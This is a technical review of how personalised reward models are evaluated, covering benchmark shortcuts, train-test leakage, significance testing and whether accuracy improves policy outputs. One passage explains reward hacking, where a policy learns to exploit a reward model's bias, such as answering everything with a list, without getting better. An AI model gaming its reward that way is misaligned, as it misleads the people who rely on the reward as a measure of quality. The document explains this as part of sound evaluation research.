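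The Bradley-Terry and SynthesizeMe models received some information about the user even in the version without a persona, so this comparison doesn't isolate the value of knowing the user. It does show that a model with more user information can score lower than one with less. A high score on the benchmark is not enough to show that a model has used a profile, however well the benchmark predicts how a reward model will steer a policy.

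### Responses written for one user

Personalized RewardBench has another weakness as a test of customisation because Gemini wrote every preferred response for the person whose choice it represents. With pairs built this way, a model can learn to recognise the circumstances in which a response was written.

Suppose Ana is a vegetarian who cycles in the evening and Ben is a retired baker. Both ask what to cook. A language model suggests a lentil curry "that will be ready before your ride" to Ana and a stew "to go with your own bread" to Ben. The rejected response in both pairs is a general list of easy dinners. Applying the same rule to everyone, "choose the response with a personal detail", ranks both pairs correctly. The rule fails only if the researchers pair Ana's curry with Ben's stew as the two options for Ana, because both contain a personal detail.

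*PersonaFeedback* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to measure such a cue. Its 8,298 pairs are based on 200 invented personas. A language model answered each question in three ways: with the relevant parts of the persona, with 80% of the persona hidden, and with no persona. Nine people then chose the answer that best suited the persona and was most helpful. Each easy pair contains the chosen answer and one that was more general or did not fit the persona. For medium and hard pairs, four language models rewrote the answers to make them closer in quality, and the nine people chose again. The pairs they agreed on less became the hard ones.

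Tao and colleagues also scored the responses for verbosity using QRM, a reward model that rates verbosity separately. For questions written for particular personas, the table gives the share of pairs in which the more verbose response was the right one. The other two columns are for models that were given the persona.

| Difficulty | Verbosity score alone | QRM's overall score | Best model tested |
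|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 84% | 76.8% | 95.5% |
| Medium | 70% | 71.2% | 77.5% |
| Hard | 61% | 65.2% | 71.3% |

On easy pairs, always choosing the more verbose response is more accurate than using QRM's overall score with the persona provided. This isn't surprising, because a response with personal details contains more detail. Verbosity is a weaker cue in the medium and hard pairs, as one would hope after the rewriting, but it doesn't disappear.

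Even if verbosity has little correlation with choice across all responses, it can still predict which response people choose within each pair. A question about tax may get two long answers and a question about dinner two short ones. The longer answer could then be the chosen one in every pair while the overall correlation stayed low, because most of the variation in length is between questions. Tao and colleagues overlook this when they argue from the low correlation that personalisation is distinct from verbosity.

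Two small reward models trained on 10,000 pairs did better on the benchmark. In each pair, GPT-4o-mini had written the preferred response with a persona and the rejected one without. The models may have learned to match answers to personas, but on the easy pairs they could also have gained by learning to prefer detailed answers to general ones.

#### One pool of responses for everyone

Eldagla and colleagues avoided this problem when they built their 60 simulated users. They wrote one pool of responses for each prompt and had every user judge that pool. They point out that if they had written separate responses for each user, a single shared direction could have separated the pairs by detecting whom a response was written for.

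For each of 60 prompts, the pool contains two responses for each of ten traits, such as confidence, with one response high in the trait and the other low. That makes 1,200 responses, however many users there are. On 37% of the distinct pairs, at least two users disagreed about which response they preferred. A model that doesn't know the user can't be right for both of them, which is why a shared direction scored only 52%.

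The users' actual preferences must also differ. In an earlier list of traits, the directions for "safety" and "values" were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.98 (1 means the same direction). Two users built on those traits would have had nearly the same preferences. Eldagla and colleagues therefore dropped most of the overlapping traits and rejected users whose preferences were too close to another's.

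With human judges, the equivalent is to show the same responses to many people, as Zhang and colleagues did for part of Community Alignment.

#### Machine-written titles and simulated choices

Rezk and colleagues found a related artefact while building Pref-LaMP, where the preferred response is the title written by the paper's author. At first, a language model wrote the rejected titles. Simple linear classifiers could then identify the preferred title by detecting machine-written text, so Rezk and colleagues replaced the generated titles with real ones from papers on similar subjects. Their shared model still reached 85%, but it could no longer do so by detecting machine-written text.

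A language model can also generate the choices between responses, rather than the responses themselves. PReF needs many users' choices on the same pairs, which PRISM doesn't contain, so Shenfeld and colleagues used simulated choices, as they acknowledge. According to Rezk and colleagues, PReF's code gives GPT-4o-mini a description of a PRISM participant, a prompt and two responses, and has it pick the response that person would prefer. This produced 90,450 choices for 1,200 simulated users, with exactly 50 choices on each of 1,809 pairs. Rezk and colleagues got about 27,000 training pairs from the participants' real ratings.

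GPT-4o-mini makes the choices for all 1,200 simulated users. When it gives the same answer regardless of the user's description, the 50 users are unanimous, and a user-blind model can be right for all of them by learning which responses GPT-4o-mini generally picks. When the description does change the answer, a customised model can learn which response GPT-4o-mini picks for, say, a retired man from Chile, though a real man of that description may prefer something else. The code also sets GPT-4o-mini's temperature to zero, which removes nearly all the randomness from its answers, so these choices lack much of the noise that limits accuracy on human choices.

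### The same responses in training and test

A dataset with sound pairs can still give inflated accuracies if researchers split it carelessly. A choice among four responses yields three pairs, each matching the winner against one of the others. Suppose researchers randomly assign each pair to the training set (80%) or the test set (20%). For any test pair, the chance that the other two are also in the test set is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. In the other 96% of cases, the training set contains at least one pair in which the same response wins.

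A lookup rule can exploit this by choosing any response that won in training and guessing otherwise. Its accuracy is

0.96 × 100% + 0.04 × 50% = 98%.

The rule contains no information about language or people. A large reward model can memorise winners in much the same way.

Leakage can also produce a false customisation gain. Suppose Ana and Ben see the same four responses, and Ana picks A while Ben picks B. Each choice gives three pairs. Assume the models have memorised the winners from other pairs in the training set.

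| Model | Ana's pairs (A over B, C and D) | Ben's pairs (B over A, C and D) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customised | 3 right | 3 right | 100% |
| Shared, ranks A and B above C and D | 2.5 right on average | 2.5 right on average | 83% |
| Other-user | 1 right on average | 1 right on average | 33% |

Ana and Ben disagree on A against B, so the shared model gets that pair right for only one of them. The other-user baseline gets it wrong and has to guess on the rest, because Ben's memorised winner isn't in Ana's other pairs. The customised model has learned nothing about Ana that would help with a new prompt, but its 17-point customisation gain and the large drop when the users are swapped would look like strong evidence that it had. Neither baseline can reveal this kind of error, so researchers have to prevent it by how they split the data.

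| What stays together in the split | How responses can still leak |
|---|---|
| Each pair | The same response is in other pairs |
| Each user's pairs | Another user judged the same responses |
| Each conversation turn | A later turn's prompt repeats the earlier response, or another user judged the same responses |
| Each conversation | Another user judged the same responses in a different conversation |
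| Each prompt, with every response and judgement | Nearly identical prompts count as different ones |

When every participant writes their own prompts, keeping each turn on one side of the split removes most of the problem. Keeping whole conversations on one side is safer, because a later turn can show which response the user chose to continue from. When many people judge the same prompt, all their judgements of it must go on the same side.

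For their simulated users, Eldagla and colleagues followed the strictest rule in the table and held out whole prompts along with every response to them. With 14,400 pairs and 1,200 responses, each response appears in 24 pairs on average, so a random split by pair would have put almost every test response in the training set as well.

Even this rule can miss near-copies, such as the repeated prompts and responses that Ghafouri and colleagues found in PRISM, so researchers should search for duplicates before dividing the data.

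A fair test on new users also needs new prompts. If Ben is absent from training but Ana's judgments of the same responses are included, the model can predict that Ben will pick whichever response Ana picked.

### Cheap checks for shortcuts

Researchers can test for most of these shortcuts with simple predictors that take minutes to run and lack the information a customised model is supposed to use.

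| Check | Information it uses | Case in which it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Length rule | Number of words or characters | Easy pairs in PersonaFeedback, where verbosity gives the right answer 84% of the time |
| Style classifier | Punctuation, sentence length, common words | LoRe's brackets; the 61–65% on Personalized RewardBench |
| Response-only classifier | The text of the responses, without the prompt or user | Machine-written titles in the first version of Pref-LaMP |
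| Lookup rule | Which responses won in training | Test responses that were also in the training set |
| User-blind reward model | The prompt and both responses | General quality, and most of the cases above |

No single check is enough. The list format added only a few characters to each rejected response in LoRe's data, so a length rule would probably have missed it. A style classifier that counted punctuation, or a person who read ten formatted pairs, would have found it immediately.

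The classifiers must use the same split as the reward model, or they can memorise responses too. It's also best to apply them to pairs, choosing the response with the higher score, so that their accuracy is comparable with the reward model's.

As another control, Eldagla and colleagues flipped each pair's label with a probability of 50% and refitted their model, which then scored 50.6% on PRISM and 49.8% on Community Alignment. This control guards against mistakes in the evaluation code that would produce high accuracy from random labels. It would not have caught the brackets, because brackets can't predict random labels.

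A dataset can be sound even if accuracy on one of these checks is above 50%, because many people do like clear, complete answers and a response-only classifier can learn this preference. Researchers have to check which features the classifier uses, and should repair the data if it uses brackets. If it uses clarity, the data may be fine, but the customised model must beat the classifier before its accuracy counts as evidence that it has learned about the user.

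The simplest user-blind check for a language model that reads a persona in its prompt is to delete the persona and run the same pairs again. Tao and colleagues include this as a "No Persona" condition. The models they compared did better with the persona on every task, so it contributed something. When the models instead received passages retrieved from the user's past material, they mostly did no better than with no persona or passages. Without the "No Persona" results, a reader might have credited the accuracy with retrieved passages to knowledge of the user.

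Ma and colleagues' main results for off-the-shelf models on Personalized RewardBench come from tests without a profile, so the best figure, 75.9%, is a baseline that a customised model should beat. The main results on PersonaFeedback come from tests with the persona, so the reader has to subtract the accuracy without it to find how much the persona helps. None of Tao and colleagues' three conditions gives the model somebody else's persona. Adding that condition would show whether the models need the right persona or whether any persona makes them favour the more detailed answer.

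## How large must an accuracy difference be before it counts?

Even when the data contain no shortcuts, a small difference in accuracy may be due to chance. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) divided 21 workers into two groups and trained a reward model for each. The group models ranked 53.2% and 52.7% of test pairs correctly, against 52.1% for a shared model, and the results table has no error bars. Whether chance could explain a gain of about one point depends on the number of test pairs, how often the models disagree, how many people supplied the pairs, and how much accuracy varies between training runs.

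### The standard error of an accuracy

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a random draw from a much larger set that researchers could have used. Another draw would give a somewhat different accuracy, and the standard error is the typical size of that variation. For an accuracy p on n independent pairs,

standard error = sqrt(p(1 − p)/n).

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured accuracy.

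| Held-out pairs | Accuracy | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 60% | 12.6 points | 35% to 85% |
| 1,000 | 65% | 1.5 points | 62% to 68% |
| 10,000 | 65% | 0.5 points | 64% to 66% |

In the test by Eldagla and colleagues, the median number of held-out pairs per PRISM user is 15. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 60% for every user. With 15 pairs each, about one user in five would have a measured accuracy of 73% or more by chance, and about one in five would have 47% or less. A chart of accuracy per user would then suggest that the model serves some people far better than others. Measuring accuracy for individual users requires far more than 15 pairs each.

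### Two models tested on the same pairs

Suppose researchers test a customised model and a shared model on the same 1,000 pairs:

| | Shared model right | Shared model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Customised model right | 600 | 60 |
| Customised model wrong | 40 | 300 |

The customised model scores 66% and the shared model 64%. If the models had been tested on different sets of 1,000 pairs, the standard error of the difference would be sqrt(1.5² + 1.5²), or about 2.1 points. Dividing the 2-point gap by this gives z ≈ 0.9. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which happens 5% of the time if the models are equally accurate.

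But both models were tested on the same pairs. Some pairs are easy for both, and on others both are marked wrong because the annotator clicked the wrong button. A sample with more easy pairs therefore raises both accuracies, and much of this chance variation cancels when we subtract one from the other.

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, describe McNemar's test as the standard way to compare two classifiers on the same items. It uses only the pairs on which exactly one model is right. If the models are equally good, each of these 100 pairs is as likely to favour one model as the other, like a coin flip. The test gives

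z = (60 − 40) / sqrt(60 + 40) = 2.0.

The same 2-point gap is now just significant, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 4 points, but it is still weak evidence. The exact probability that 100 coin flips split at least as unevenly as 60 to 40 is 5.7%, so whether the result is significant at the 5% level depends on which version of the test is used.

A reader can't run McNemar's test from the two accuracies alone. Models that score 66% and 64% might disagree on as few as 20 of the 1,000 pairs, which gives z = 4.5, or on as many as 700, which gives z = 0.8. Papers should therefore report how many pairs only the first model ranked correctly and how many only the second did. Miller recommends reporting the paired difference with its standard error, which serves the same purpose.

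Separate intervals for each model are not a substitute, because two intervals can overlap even when the difference in accuracy is significant. In the example above, they run from 63% to 69% and from 61% to 67%. Separate intervals show only how precisely the test measured each accuracy. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) reports intervals of this kind, such as 54.95% ± 1.24 points for a judge that received PRISM participants' demographic details.

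A generative reward model that samples its text at random adds another source of noise, because it may produce a different verdict if run again on the same pair. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that in paired comparisons of language models this noise is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. Running each pair several times and averaging the results reduces this noise. A scalar model normally gives the same score every time, so repeating the test wouldn't help.

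### Many pairs from the same user

The formulas so far assume that pairs are independent, but a model that misjudges Ana's taste will probably get many of her pairs wrong. Her fifteenth pair therefore adds less information than a pair from someone new. The design effect measures how much this increases the variance (the square of the standard error):

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here m is the number of pairs per user. The intraclass correlation ρ is 0 if results from one user are no more alike than results from different users, and 1 if, for each user, the model is right on all pairs or wrong on all of them. With m = 15 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 14 × 0.1 = 2.4. A test with 1,000 pairs is then only as precise as one with about 417 independent pairs, and the standard error rises from 1.5 to 2.3 points.

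At an average accuracy of 65%, even a ρ of 0.1 means that the model's true accuracy varies between users with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. The value of 0.1 is an assumption. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which applies the same formula to preference labels, nobody has directly measured the intraclass correlation among the annotators who supply them.

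Clustering can greatly increase the standard error in other tests of language models. Miller found that on a reading-comprehension test where many questions share a passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. On another test of the same kind, it was only 10% larger. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small.

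The main question for a customisation gain is whether the differences between the two models cluster by user. They probably do, because customisation may help some people a lot and others hardly at all, as in Dong and colleagues' PersonalLLM test.

Researchers can avoid guessing ρ by using a bootstrap that resamples whole users. *Not All Is Lost* (2026), a study of personalised recommendations, describes the procedure, which works for preference pairs as follows:

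1. Group the held-out pairs by user.
2. Draw users at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original test. Some users will appear twice or more and others not at all. Keep all the pairs of every user drawn.
3. Compute the customised model's accuracy minus the shared model's on this sample.
4. Repeat 10,000 times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results form a 95% interval.

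Resampling users also accounts for the overlap between the three pairs that come from one choice among four responses, since all three belong to the same user. It doesn't account for many people judging the same prompt, as in part of Community Alignment. That requires resampling prompts as well.

The bootstrap is also unreliable with very few users. With the five Reddit TL;DR workers in Dong and colleagues' version, it can draw only 126 different samples. A test on five people can show whether customisation helped those five, but it gives little evidence about anyone else. Personalized RewardBench, by Ma and colleagues, has only one question per person, so its questions are not clustered by user.

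### Variation between training runs

A model's accuracy also depends on the random seed, a number that determines its starting values and the order of its training data. In the tuning runs of Eldagla and colleagues, the starting values alone moved validation accuracy by about ±3 points. If that is a standard deviation and a team trains each of two models once with different seeds, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of sqrt(3² + 3²), or 4.2 points, before adding the error from the choice of test pairs. A 1-point gain could then easily come from the seeds alone.

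The final fits varied much less across seeds than the tuning runs did. With ten seeds on 941 Community Alignment users, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.06 points after 1,500 training steps and 0.03 after 10,000. Shorter training or fewer users might explain the larger variation during tuning. Seed variation can differ a hundredfold within one project, so researchers need to measure it for the models they are comparing.

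Small variation between seeds doesn't make an accuracy precise, because every run uses the same test pairs. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) gives this warning after running a finished vision-language model three times and finding standard deviations below 0.5 points. It calls the choice of test items the dominant source of uncertainty. Training a new model for each run can add more variation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) did this and found that variation between runs was about twice the sampling error of ±3.4 points on a 1,000-item test.

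An error bar for a customisation gain should cover variation across both seeds and users. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) does this with a crossed bootstrap, which resamples the two independently.

Xu, Wei and colleagues reported standard deviations over five runs, which we can use to test PerSPL's gains over a shared model. For seen users on Chatbot Arena, the standard error of the 2.7-point gain is sqrt(3.0²/5 + 2.0²/5), or 1.6 points, so the gain is 1.7 standard errors. On Reddit TL;DR, the gain of 7.5 points is 3.4 standard errors. Because five runs give only a rough estimate of the variation, a gain must exceed about 2.5 standard errors to be significant, rather than the usual 1.96. Only the Reddit TL;DR gain does, although comparing the two models run by run could give a more precise answer if they used the same data splits.

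### Two accuracies for one model on PRISM

Rezk and colleagues report in their main text that their shared model scored 77.9% on PRISM, but an appendix gives 64.5%. The higher figure comes from one test pair for each of 139 unseen users, and the lower one from all of those users' test pairs. The higher figure equals 325 correct out of 417, which fits three training runs, each tested on 139 pairs.

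Could chance explain a gap of 13.4 points? If the true accuracy is 64.5%, the standard error on 139 pairs is

sqrt(0.645 × 0.355 / 139) = 4.1 points.

The gap is 3.3 times the standard error from random sampling, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about once in 1,000 tries. The paper's error bar of ±3.55 points covers only the variation between seeds. Assuming three runs, that variation gives their average a standard error of about 2 points. Combining it with the sampling error gives a total standard error of 4.5 points and raises the probability to about 3 in 1,000.

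This somewhat overstates the case against chance, because the shared model has the largest gap of the nine reward models in the test. All nine score higher on the subset, by 2.9 to 13.4 points, with an average of 8.3. These gaps aren't independent evidence, because the models ranked the same 139 pairs, and a sample that happened to be easy would raise most of their accuracies together. If the accuracies were perfectly correlated, the average gap would be only about two standard errors. Chance is therefore possible, but it's more likely that the 139 pairs were easier than the rest for some systematic reason.

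Rezk and colleagues say they used the subset because another measurement in the same experiment required a lot of computation, but they don't say how they picked each user's pair. If their code took the first pair in each user's file, the subset could contain mostly opening turns, or mostly clear preferences if the file listed pairs by the difference in ratings. Taking one pair per user also weights users equally, but this could explain the gap only if the model were much more accurate for people who supplied few pairs. Drawing one pair per user at random a thousand times would show how unusual 77.9% is, without any new training.

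The 64.5% figure is the better estimate of the model's accuracy on unseen users. Its reported error bar of ±0.41 points again includes only the variation between seeds. The full test set has at most about 2,000 pairs, and with ρ = 0.1 the sampling error is about 1.6 points.

The shared model leads on both versions of the test, so the discrepancy doesn't reverse Rezk and colleagues' conclusion about PRISM. But neither version shows that customisation made predictions worse. The shared model's lead over PReF, the best customised model, is 3.6 points on the subset, or five pairs out of 139, and 1.8 points on the full test. If exactly one of the two models is right on 10% of pairs and ρ is 0.1, the 95% interval for the customisation gain on the full test runs from −3.9 to +0.3 points. The interval would be wider if the models disagreed more often.

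### How many pairs would show a 1-point gain?

A test's power is the probability that it finds a significant difference when a real one of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives a formula for the smallest difference that McNemar's test would detect with this power. With the design effect added, it is

detectable gain = (1.96 + 0.84) × sqrt(design effect × d / n),

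where d is the share of pairs on which exactly one model is right. The table assumes that d is 10% and ρ is 0.1 everywhere.

| Test | Users | Pairs | Detectable gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM subset, Rezk and colleagues | 139 | 139 | 7.5 points |
| Full PRISM test, Rezk and colleagues | 139 | About 2,000 | 3.0 points |
| Community Alignment, Eldagla and colleagues | 200 | 9,010 | 2.2 points |
| Personalized RewardBench, Ma and colleagues | 2,830 | 2,830 | 1.7 points |
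| PRISM, Eldagla and colleagues | 1,029 | 15,754 | 1.1 points |

Personalized RewardBench can detect a smaller gain than the Community Alignment test with fewer than a third as many pairs, because each pair comes from a different person. The Community Alignment test may be able to detect a smaller gain than the table shows, because the heavily penalised personal parts probably changed the ranking of few pairs. If d was 1%, the detectable gain was 0.7 points.

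A small test can miss a real gain or exaggerate one. Card and colleagues warn that significant results from tests with low power tend to overstate the true difference. On the 139-pair subset, a measured gain must be at least 5.3 points to be significant under the assumptions above. A true gain of 1 point could therefore reach significance only if it were measured at more than five times its actual size.

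To find the number of pairs needed for a 1-point gain, we can rearrange the formula:

n = 2.80² × design effect × d / 0.01².

With d = 10% and independent pairs, this gives about 7,900. With 15 pairs per user and ρ = 0.1, it gives about 18,800.

| Pairs on which exactly one model is right | Pairs needed if independent | Pairs needed at 15 per user | Users needed at 15 pairs each |
|---|---|---|---|
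| 5% | 3,900 | 9,400 | 630 |
| 10% | 7,900 | 18,800 | 1,260 |
| 20% | 15,700 | 37,700 | 2,510 |

These figures are for two already trained models, so they don't include variation between seeds. Detecting a half-point gain would take four times as many pairs as detecting a 1-point gain. Collecting more pairs from the same people has limited benefit. With d = 10% and ρ = 0.1, detecting a 1-point gain with 80% power takes at least 785 users, however many pairs each supplies.

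## Does higher accuracy make a language model serve its users better?

Users see only the policy's responses, so a gain in the reward model's accuracy, even one too large to be luck, helps them only if it improves those responses. Rezk and colleagues point out that most papers on customised reward models assume this improvement without testing it.

### How a reward model steers a policy

Best-of-N sampling is the use of a reward model most similar to the accuracy test. With N = 2, the reward model chooses between two responses from the same language model, and its accuracy on such pairs equals how often the user gets the response they prefer. If customisation raises that accuracy by 2 percentage points, the user gets the better response on a net 2 more prompts in 100. However, the pairs in a test set often come from different language models, and a reward model may be worse at telling apart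 two responses from the same model.

With a larger N, only the top-scoring response matters. Suppose a reward model puts 63 of 64 responses in the correct order but gives its highest score to the worst one. It ranks 1,953 of the 2,016 pairs correctly, an accuracy of 97%, yet the user gets the worst response.

In reinforcement learning, the policy changes during training and starts writing responses unlike any in the test set. If the reward model slightly overvalues bulleted lists, the policy may learn to answer everything with a list. The reward then rises but the responses don't get better, which is called reward hacking. Engineers usually limit it with a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from its starting point.

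Reward-guided decoding leaves the policy unchanged and intervenes while it writes. At each step, the method that Rezk and colleagues used takes the policy's most likely next tokens and picks the token v with the highest

score(v) = log π(v) + λ · r_u(v).

Here π(v) is the policy's probability for v, r_u(v) is the reward model's score for v given the prompt and the text so far, and λ is the weight on the reward. Suppose the next word could be "brief", with a probability of 0.5 and a reward of 0.2, or "detailed", with a probability of 0.3 and a reward of 0.9. With λ = 1, the combined scores are −0.49 for "brief" and −0.30 for "detailed", so the policy writes "detailed". With λ = 0.5, they are −0.59 and −0.75, so it writes "brief".

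Guided decoding requires more of a reward model than the accuracy test does. The model learned from finished responses but has to score unfinished ones, and its scores must be on a suitable scale relative to the policy's probabilities. Rezk and colleagues chose guided decoding because they consider reinforcement learning for every user too expensive and best-of-N sampling too slow.

### Policy accuracy

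To test guided decoding, Rezk and colleagues defined policy accuracy as the share of held-out pairs in which the full decoding score, summed over a response's tokens, is higher for the preferred response. The test measures whether the policy and reward model together rank existing responses as the user did, and the policy generates no text.

The table gives the results for Reddit TL;DR with the smallest and largest policies. GenARM is a user-blind reward model designed to score text token by token.

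| Reward model | Accuracy | Policy accuracy, 135M policy | Policy accuracy, 1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy alone) | | 62.0% | 64.6% |
| LoRe | 82.6% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| Separate networks, averaged version | 77.8% | 52.9% | 52.9% |
| Small separate network per user | 76.8% | 50.0% | 55.1% |
| Shared | 73.7% | 58.8% | 60.3% |
| VPL | 68.7% | 59.8% | 60.7% |
| PReF | 65.3% | 46.7% | 49.7% |
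| GenARM | 53.7% | 53.1% | 62.6% |
| Shared, score averaged over tokens | 38.7% | 53.1% | 62.5% |

LoRe keeps nearly all its accuracy and is the only reward model that beats the policy on its own. The separate networks are more accurate than the shared model but have lower policy accuracy.

Rezk and colleagues used Kendall's tau to compare the ranking of reward models by accuracy with their ranking by policy accuracy. Tau is 1 if the two rankings agree on every pair of models, 0 if they agree on half, and −1 if they agree on none. It was 0.31 for the smallest policy, which means that the more accurate of two reward models also had the higher policy accuracy about 65% of the time. For the larger policies it was 0.08 to 0.09, or about 54% of the time. With only eight reward models, the standard error of tau is almost 0.3, so the true relationship could be moderately strong or absent.

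Part of the drop below the policy alone may come from a difference in the formulas. The paper defines the score for the policy alone as an average over tokens, but the guided scores as sums, which favour short responses. Suppose the preferred summary has 30 tokens with an average log-probability of −2, and the other has 20 tokens with an average of −2.5. The preferred summary has the higher average, but the other has the higher sum (−50 against −60). Using averages for both scores would show how much of the drop comes from the reward models.

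On PRISM, tau was between 0.17 and 0.29 for four policies. Rezk and colleagues write that VPL had the highest policy accuracy even though its reward-model accuracy was 9.5 points below the shared model's. Their appendix shows this only for the two smaller policies, where VPL led by fewer than three pairs out of 139. The shared model was slightly ahead with the two larger policies.

### Comparing the output with what users wrote

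Policy accuracy still measures ranking, so Rezk and colleagues also had policies write titles for the abstracts in Pref-LaMP and compared them with the researchers' own titles. Their main measure was ROUGE-1, which counts shared words. If the real title is "Learning to Rank with Few Labels" and the policy writes "Ranking with Few Labels", three words match, which is 3/4 of the policy's title and 3/6 of the real one. ROUGE-1 is usually the harmonic mean of these two fractions, here 60 out of 100.

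These are the results with a 7-billion-parameter policy. The last column gives the share of titles that each reward model scored higher than the unguided policy's titles.

| Guidance | Accuracy | ROUGE-1 | Win rate by its own scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 45.5 | |
| Shared model | 85.0% | 46.0 | 99.9% |
| LoRe, alternating training | 85.0% | 41.1 | 96.3% |
| Shared, score averaged over tokens | 84.7% | 38.9 | 84.4% |
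| GenARM | 83.9% | 45.2 | 99.8% |
| Separate networks, averaged version | 67.3% | 45.9 | 69.9% |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 46.0 | 73.7% |
| PReF | 51.5% | 45.8 | 55.5% |
| VPL | 43.6% | 37.6 | 48.4% |
| Random examples from the user in the prompt | | 47.4 | |
| Retrieved examples from the user in the prompt | | 48.9 | |

More accurate reward models did not lead to titles closer to the author's. Kendall's tau between accuracy and ROUGE-1 was −0.11 at this size and between −0.13 and −0.15 for the three smaller policies. These values are too close to zero to show that accuracy is harmful, but they don't support choosing a reward model by its accuracy.

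The shared model, LoRe and the averaged networks differ in accuracy by up to 19 points, yet their ROUGE-1 scores are within 0.05 points of each other. Their scores on two other measures of similarity are just as close, and this holds at every policy size. Most likely, the policy wrote nearly the same titles with all three because λ, the reward's weight, was so small that the reward rarely changed a word. Rezk and colleagues chose λ partly for ROUGE-1 and fluency, so a reward model that damaged the text would have received little weight. If λ was that small, the test shows that none of the three could usefully guide this policy word by word, but it doesn't show how well they would choose between finished titles.

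Putting examples in the prompt worked better for the larger policies. For each new abstract, Rezk and colleagues retrieved eight relevant examples from the user's past data.

| Policy size | No guidance | Best reward-guided method | Retrieved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 40.3 | 41.4 | 40.0 |
| 1.5B | 43.8 | 45.5 | 44.0 |
| 3B | 44.9 | 45.2 | 46.8 |
| 7B | 45.5 | 46.0 | 48.9 |

With the 7B policy, retrieved examples beat the best reward-guided method by 2.9 points, but they did worse with the two smaller policies. Rezk and colleagues recommend retrieved examples for policies with at least 3 billion parameters. However, the comparison lacks a baseline that uses another user's examples. The eight examples also show the policy what academic titles in that subject look like, so examples from another researcher in the same field might have helped as much.

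ROUGE-1 is also an imperfect measure of what users want. A researcher might prefer the policy's title to their own, but it would still score low if it used different words.

### Why a reward model shouldn't judge its own output

The shared model improved 99.9% of the titles by its own scores, but ROUGE-1 rose by only half a point. GenARM had a win rate of 99.8%, but its titles were slightly less similar to the authors' titles than the unguided policy's were.

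We should expect rates like these when the same reward model guides the writing and scores the result, because the decoding method searches for text that the reward model scores highly and the unguided policy doesn't. Even a scorer that assigned random numbers would produce a high win rate. If it picked the highest-scoring of 16 responses and compared that pick with one new response, the pick would win 16 times out of 17, or 94% of the time.

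The three reward models with nearly equal ROUGE-1 scores had win rates of 70%, 74% and 99.9%. If the policy really wrote almost the same titles with each, these differences come from the reward models used as judges, not from the titles. A low win rate is more informative. VPL's 48.4% means that guidance failed to raise even VPL's own scores.

Using people as judges doesn't fully solve this problem if the reward model learned from the same kind of approval. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) warns that training and evaluation then tend to fail together. For example, annotators who reward confident errors during training will also approve of them when judging the policy's output. Pref-LaMP avoids this by comparing the output with text the user wrote before the policy produced anything.

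### Choosing among 64 responses

In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) tested best-of-N sampling on nine datasets, including headlines, paper titles and answers to questions. A 7-billion-parameter policy was given the user's profile and generated 64 responses per prompt. An oracle then picked the response most similar to the user's reference text, measured by ROUGE-L, which counts words that appear in the same order in both texts. The researchers also selected responses with four off-the-shelf reward models, which were given the profile but not the reference text.

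The best of the four reward models achieved at most 23% of the oracle's improvement over a single response, and less than 12% on eight of the nine datasets. On the three question-answering datasets, choosing from 64 responses was no better than taking the first. On paper titles, two of the reward models made worse choices as the number of responses grew.

The oracle sets an unfairly high standard. Among 64 titles, one will share more words with the author's by luck, and a selector without access to the author's title can't identify it. Luck seems to matter here, since ROUGE-L and BLEU, another measure of overlap, ranked the same response first for only 12% to 37% of prompts.

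Ma, Zhang and Zhao trained a ranking network of about 3 million parameters on the policy's own responses. It beat all four reward models, which had 7 or 8 billion parameters, on every dataset. Its training used ROUGE-L scores, which gave it an advantage on that measure, but the responses it chose also had the highest BLEU scores on all nine datasets. Fine-tuning one of the large reward models on the same kind of data worked better still. Training on this policy's responses therefore seems to matter more than model size.

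Another test of customised reward models used three datasets in which the policy explains why a product or place suits the user. GPO scored slightly higher than the small network, VPL scored about the same, and PAL, PReF and LoRe scored lower. When each user was given the fitted parameters or past examples of a different user, ROUGE-L changed by at most 0.0008 on a scale from 0 to 1 for every trained method, so the choices hardly depended on whose preferences the model had learned.

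Ma, Zhang and Zhao suggest that the policy had already used the profile when it wrote the responses. All 64 responses suited the user to some extent, which left little for a customised reward model to add. Accuracy on held-out pairs doesn't measure this overlap, because the pairs are the same whatever information the deployed policy receives. A company whose policy already receives the user's history should therefore test whether also customising the reward model improves the responses.

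### Does accuracy on Personalized RewardBench predict better responses?

Ma and colleagues claim that higher accuracy does make a language model serve its users better. They used each of six user-blind reward models to steer a policy with 0.5 billion parameters, first by choosing the best of 16 responses and then by training the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method. A larger language model that could see the user's criteria graded the results. The accuracies below are averages over the benchmark's three domains.

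| Reward model | Accuracy | Grade, best of 16 | Grade after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 (1st) | 0.333 (1st) |
| Skywork-V2 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 (5th) | 0.142 (4th) |
| Skywork-V2 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 (3rd) | 0.165 (3rd) |
| Skywork-V2 3B | 66.8% | 0.189 (4th) | 0.093 (5th) |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 (6th) | 0.077 (6th) |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 (2nd) | 0.329 (2nd) |
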